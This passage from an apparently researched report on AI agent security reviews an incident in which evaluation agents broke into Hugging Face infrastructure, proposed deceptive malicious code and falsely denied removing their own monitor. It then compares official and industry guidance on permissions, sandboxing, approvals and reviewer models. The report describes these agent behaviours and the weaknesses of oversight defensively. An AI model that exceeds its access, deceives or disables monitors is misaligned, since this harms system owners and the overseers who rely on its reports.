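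The investigation also had a problem with independence. METR couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, by hand in the time available. It had agents read them instead, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent's proposed change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. METR spot-checked the work but can't rule out further errors or deliberate deception.

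### Hindsight

The early warnings look obvious in hindsight. Judging the 27 June decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts the on-call staff had received and how many had proved harmless. Scanning is part of a hacking evaluation, so a team that stopped every evaluation at the first sign of it might complete very few.

It is also easier to name the missing default after an incident, as Christodorescu and colleagues' review of eleven attacks showed, and the table above relies on the same hindsight. Almost any security failure involves some access that turned out to be unnecessary, but it matters to a developer whether anyone could have identified that access in advance. Someone clearly could have done so for the Replit database and the cloud credentials. This is less clear for the package service, because agents needed to install software and the service was meant to be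 the safe way to do it.

OpenAI's claims about what would have stopped the intrusion need similar caution. It ran its automated reviewer on records from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. But by then OpenAI knew what had happened, and the agents in those records weren't trying to get past that reviewer. The exercise resembles testing a defense against a fixed set of attacks, which tends to overstate protection.

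### Tests with safeguards removed

Both OpenAI and AISI had switched off protections that customers' agents normally have. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the harness and standing instructions from its products could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The models were also trying to solve hacking tasks, and the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was a prototype trained for persistence. The frequency of misbehaviour in these tests is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent that answers email or fixes parsers would misbehave.

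The isolation failures apply more directly to products. OpenAI and AISI removed safeguards that influence or filter what a model does, so they relied on the environment to contain whatever it tried. A shared service that agents can write to, or an internet connection open to every site, gives an agent in a product the same access. The product's other safeguards make the agent less likely to use that access, but they don't remove it.

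## What governments, standards bodies and laboratories recommend

Developers have to set up agents now, without statistics on how often each default prevents an incident. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have published guidance for developers. The experts who wrote it may know of failures that never became public, but readers usually can't check what evidence supports a recommendation.

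### Who wrote the guidance, and whom it binds

The guidance with the most official backing is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six national cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US wrote it. It is only advice, and the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

OWASP, an open community that works on software security, has published a list of the ten most critical security risks for agents, which draws on more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). It has also published a verification standard with 191 testable requirements at three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 for critical infrastructure and similar uses. Both texts are voluntary, but OWASP suggests that buyers refer to the requirements when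 they evaluate vendors, and a requirement written into a contract binds the vendor. *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* is a pre-release draft of the standard's chapter on agents, and the final version may word some requirements differently.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must apply to their systems. The current edition, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is older than today's agents, but it includes separation of duties (AC-5) and least privilege (AC-6). The US Department of Education's *Access Control Standards* apply both controls to all but the department's lowest-risk systems.

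AC-6 covers agents. STIG Viewer's *Least Privilege* reproduces the control, which applies to "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as to the users themselves. AC-5 is harder to apply to agents because it divides work among "different individuals or roles", according to STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*. An agency that had never defined proposing and approving a payment as separate roles could therefore let one agent do both.

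NIST plans to adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue of controls to single agents and to groups of agents. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, had no draft for either in October 2026. The title follows a White House order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". NIST also runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which OpenAI cites as one of the efforts to extend existing frameworks to agents.

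The other two texts come from companies that sell agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* in June 2026. OpenAI's enterprise guide followed in August. Neither document is binding, even on the companies themselves.

### The four defaults compared

| Guidance | Least privilege | Isolation | Input validation | Non-self-grading |
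|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six cyber agencies | The minimum for each task, expiring when it ends | Sandboxes and separate zones, with no write access to logs | For all inputs, as a partial protection | Designers or operators decide when an action needs approval |
| OWASP's draft chapter | Rules for each tool and for the values it receives | A sandbox for every tool | Strict formats for whatever tools return | The model never makes access decisions |
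| Frontier Model Forum | Only what is strictly necessary, weighed against usability | Sandboxes and network limits | Validation and detection, but not detection alone | Limits outside the agent's reasoning |
| OpenAI | Access tied to the task | Limits on files, processes and network | Untrusted content can't authorise sensitive actions | Reviews that only advise are never the sole protection |

The cyber agencies illustrate least privilege with an agent that installs software updates and can write anywhere on a company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider has no authority over the logs. Either narrower write access or the agencies' rule that agents can't write to logs would have protected the logs.

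The Frontier Model Forum puts more emphasis on the drawbacks of narrow permissions. Granting access for one task and then revoking it suits a single request, but many people want an agent for recurring work, such as updating a calendar from their email every day. They would have to either renew the permission each day or leave it in place.

These organizations claim less for input validation. The agencies say input controls can "partially mitigate" common risks, and the Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone while research on prompt injection is still maturing. OWASP's strict formats suit short fields, like those in Alhindi's invoice parser, but not free text.

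### Permission and success

The principle that an agent should not judge itself applies to both its permissions and its success, and OWASP's draft is the most explicit about permissions. Application code or a policy engine must make every access decision, "never" the model, and model output indicating that a user is allowed to do something must not override a check. These requirements belong to level 2, the level OWASP recommends for most production systems. Level 1 already requires the software running the agent to restrict tools and their arguments.

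The agencies recommend nearly the same rule. They would forbid agents to change their own privileges and would have people review any request to delete logs. OpenAI wants limits that still work when the agent is mistaken or misaligned. The Frontier Model Forum recommends limits that nobody can override by manipulating the agent's context, but it doesn't discuss who should confirm an agent's results.

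There is less guidance on checking whether an agent's action succeeded. OWASP's draft requires checks after an action to confirm that it had the intended outcome and to detect side effects. It doesn't specify who performs them, so a developer could arguably comply by asking the agent. The agencies go further and recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare the agent's reports with the logs. That would catch an agent that falsely denied removing its own monitor, provided that the agent couldn't edit the logs.

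### A payment within every limit

OpenAI's example of the invoice agent that tries to renew a lapsing subscription shows why the decision about permission has to take the task into account. OpenAI compares three ways of handling the renewal:

- An employee recognises the renewal as a new commitment and refers it to someone with the authority to make it.
- Conventional software stops, because the renewal matches none of its rules.
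- An agent may infer that processing invoices depends on the subscription, and try to pay.

The renewal could pass every check on the vendor, the amount and the agent's credential, because those checks apply to payments in general, not to the task.

OpenAI recommends tying the agent's authority to the task and requiring independent approval for anything beyond it. A policy gate could do this by releasing a payment only if it matches an approved invoice and an existing purchase order. The renewal has neither, so the gate would send it to a person. Someone has to think of this rule in advance. The agent must also be unable to create purchase orders, because otherwise it could authorise its own payment.

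OWASP's list of risks includes a principle similar to least privilege, called "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains it as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. For example, an agent might have access to a payment tool but not be free to decide what to buy.

### What an agent can reach and what it can complete

OpenAI distinguishes between an agent's reachable surface and its maximum completed effect. The reachable surface is everything the agent can access, do or contact. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

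For example, an agent might summarise customers' cases and draft replies. It can read sensitive records and write a message to an outsider, but a person must approve each reply before it goes out. Approval controls only those replies, so the agent could still disclose the records if it had another way to send data out. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's access to the data as well as the outgoing message.

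Limits on individual actions don't cap their combined effect. If the invoice agent can pay up to €500 per invoice and no rule covers the total, its maximum completed effect is at least €50,000, because it could make 100 payments before anyone had to decide anything. OWASP's draft addresses this by requiring a spending budget for each run at level 1, and a running total that stops the whole chain of requests at level 2.

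An approval step reduces the maximum completed effect only if the decision is really independent.

### How much weight to give human approval

OWASP's draft relies heavily on human approval. Level 1 requires explicit approval before any privileged or irreversible action, such as a financial transfer, so a company that pays 200 invoices a day would need 200 approvals. OpenAI would let routine invoices through without approval and require it only for new commitments. People would probably review the remaining requests more carefully, but the software would have to identify routine invoices correctly.

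The agencies also require approval for high-impact actions and call human oversight an essential prerequisite. The Frontier Model Forum considers user confirmation a core safeguard, but says some forms of it may create "the illusion of oversight" because users ignore the prompts or click through them. OWASP's list of risks includes a related problem, which Auth0, a company that sells login software, describes as agents manipulating people into unsafe actions.

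The measurements support doubts about human approval. In Anthropic's test, professional testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. OWASP's draft would have the system display the complete command, recipient and amount so that reviewers can check them, but reviewers could still approve without reading carefully.

Other parts of OWASP's approval rules have better support. They require an approval to apply to the exact action, work only once and expire after a set time. Jing found that approvals not tied to the exact action could let a changed file run, and Dongol showed how an injected call can use up an approval meant for something else.

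### How much weight to give a reviewing model

The agencies recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. They would accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and they add human approval only when the stakes are high. OWASP's draft appears to rule out approval by agents when it grants access, because the draft requires that decision to come from code.

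OpenAI's guide warns against relying on advisory checks alone, but it also recommends "guardian agents" that can evaluate and authorise another agent's access. These positions are consistent if a guardian's only power is to refuse access that a fixed rule would allow. If a guardian can grant access that the rules don't provide, it is no longer advisory, and the system depends on its judgement.

The value of several approvals depends on how different the approving agents are, and the agencies' guidance doesn't specify how different they should be. Until someone measures the differences within a particular set of agents, it seems safer to let those agents veto moderate-risk actions than authorise them.

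### How independent is the agreement?

In January 2026, NIST asked the public for information on the security of AI agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement among respondents that established security principles still apply but need adapting. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an outside analysis of the responses, notes that Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum called for at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model.

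Many respondents had products to sell. Okta, which sells identity management, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities". Industry groups also had reasons to resist strict rules. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, warned that overly prescriptive regulation could hold back useful agents without improving security. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the software industry group BSA argued that agents are hard to control with rule-based measures because they are unpredictable. That is a fair objection to rules that depend on predicting what an agent will do, but not to limits on what it can access.

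The sources also overlap. The Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic (2026) both responded to NIST, the Forum's brief cites Anthropic's response, and OpenAI's guide cites NIST's summary of all the responses. John Sotiropoulos, who chaired OWASP's list of agent risks, also wrote the implementation guide for the UK government's code on AI security (Sotiropoulos, 2026). The six agencies recommend both texts as further reading. Agreement among these documents is therefore much weaker evidence for a recommendation than agreement among separate investigations would be.

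The companies' admission that a model can't be its own safeguard deserves somewhat more weight because it reflects poorly on their products. But it also partly suits them. The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a "shared responsibility" and assigns sandboxes, narrow permissions and monitoring to the businesses that deploy agents, so those businesses would pay much of the cost.

The sharpest disagreement is about how much work agents should do. The agencies advise using them only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and putting containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. By that standard, companies probably shouldn't use agents to pay invoices yet. OpenAI expects companies to expand what agents may do as evidence accumulates, and warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards less supervised tools. The agencies are held responsible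 for breaches but not for lost productivity, while OpenAI earns money when companies use agents more.

### Recommendations without tests

The agencies, the Frontier Model Forum and OpenAI report no experiments that applied their recommendations and measured the results. OpenAI's examples are hypothetical, and its guide doesn't discuss its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which happened a month before the guide appeared. The agencies acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. The Frontier Model Forum says the field still lacks standard benchmarks, among other things.

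An auditor can check whether an agent meets OWASP's standard, such as whether it runs in a sandbox or whether approvals expire, but the audit doesn't measure how many attacks those measures stop. Because the standard is divided into levels, an experiment to test their effect would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could run the same agent on the same tasks and attacks, first with only the level 1 requirements and then with level 2 added, and compare the attack success rates and false denials.
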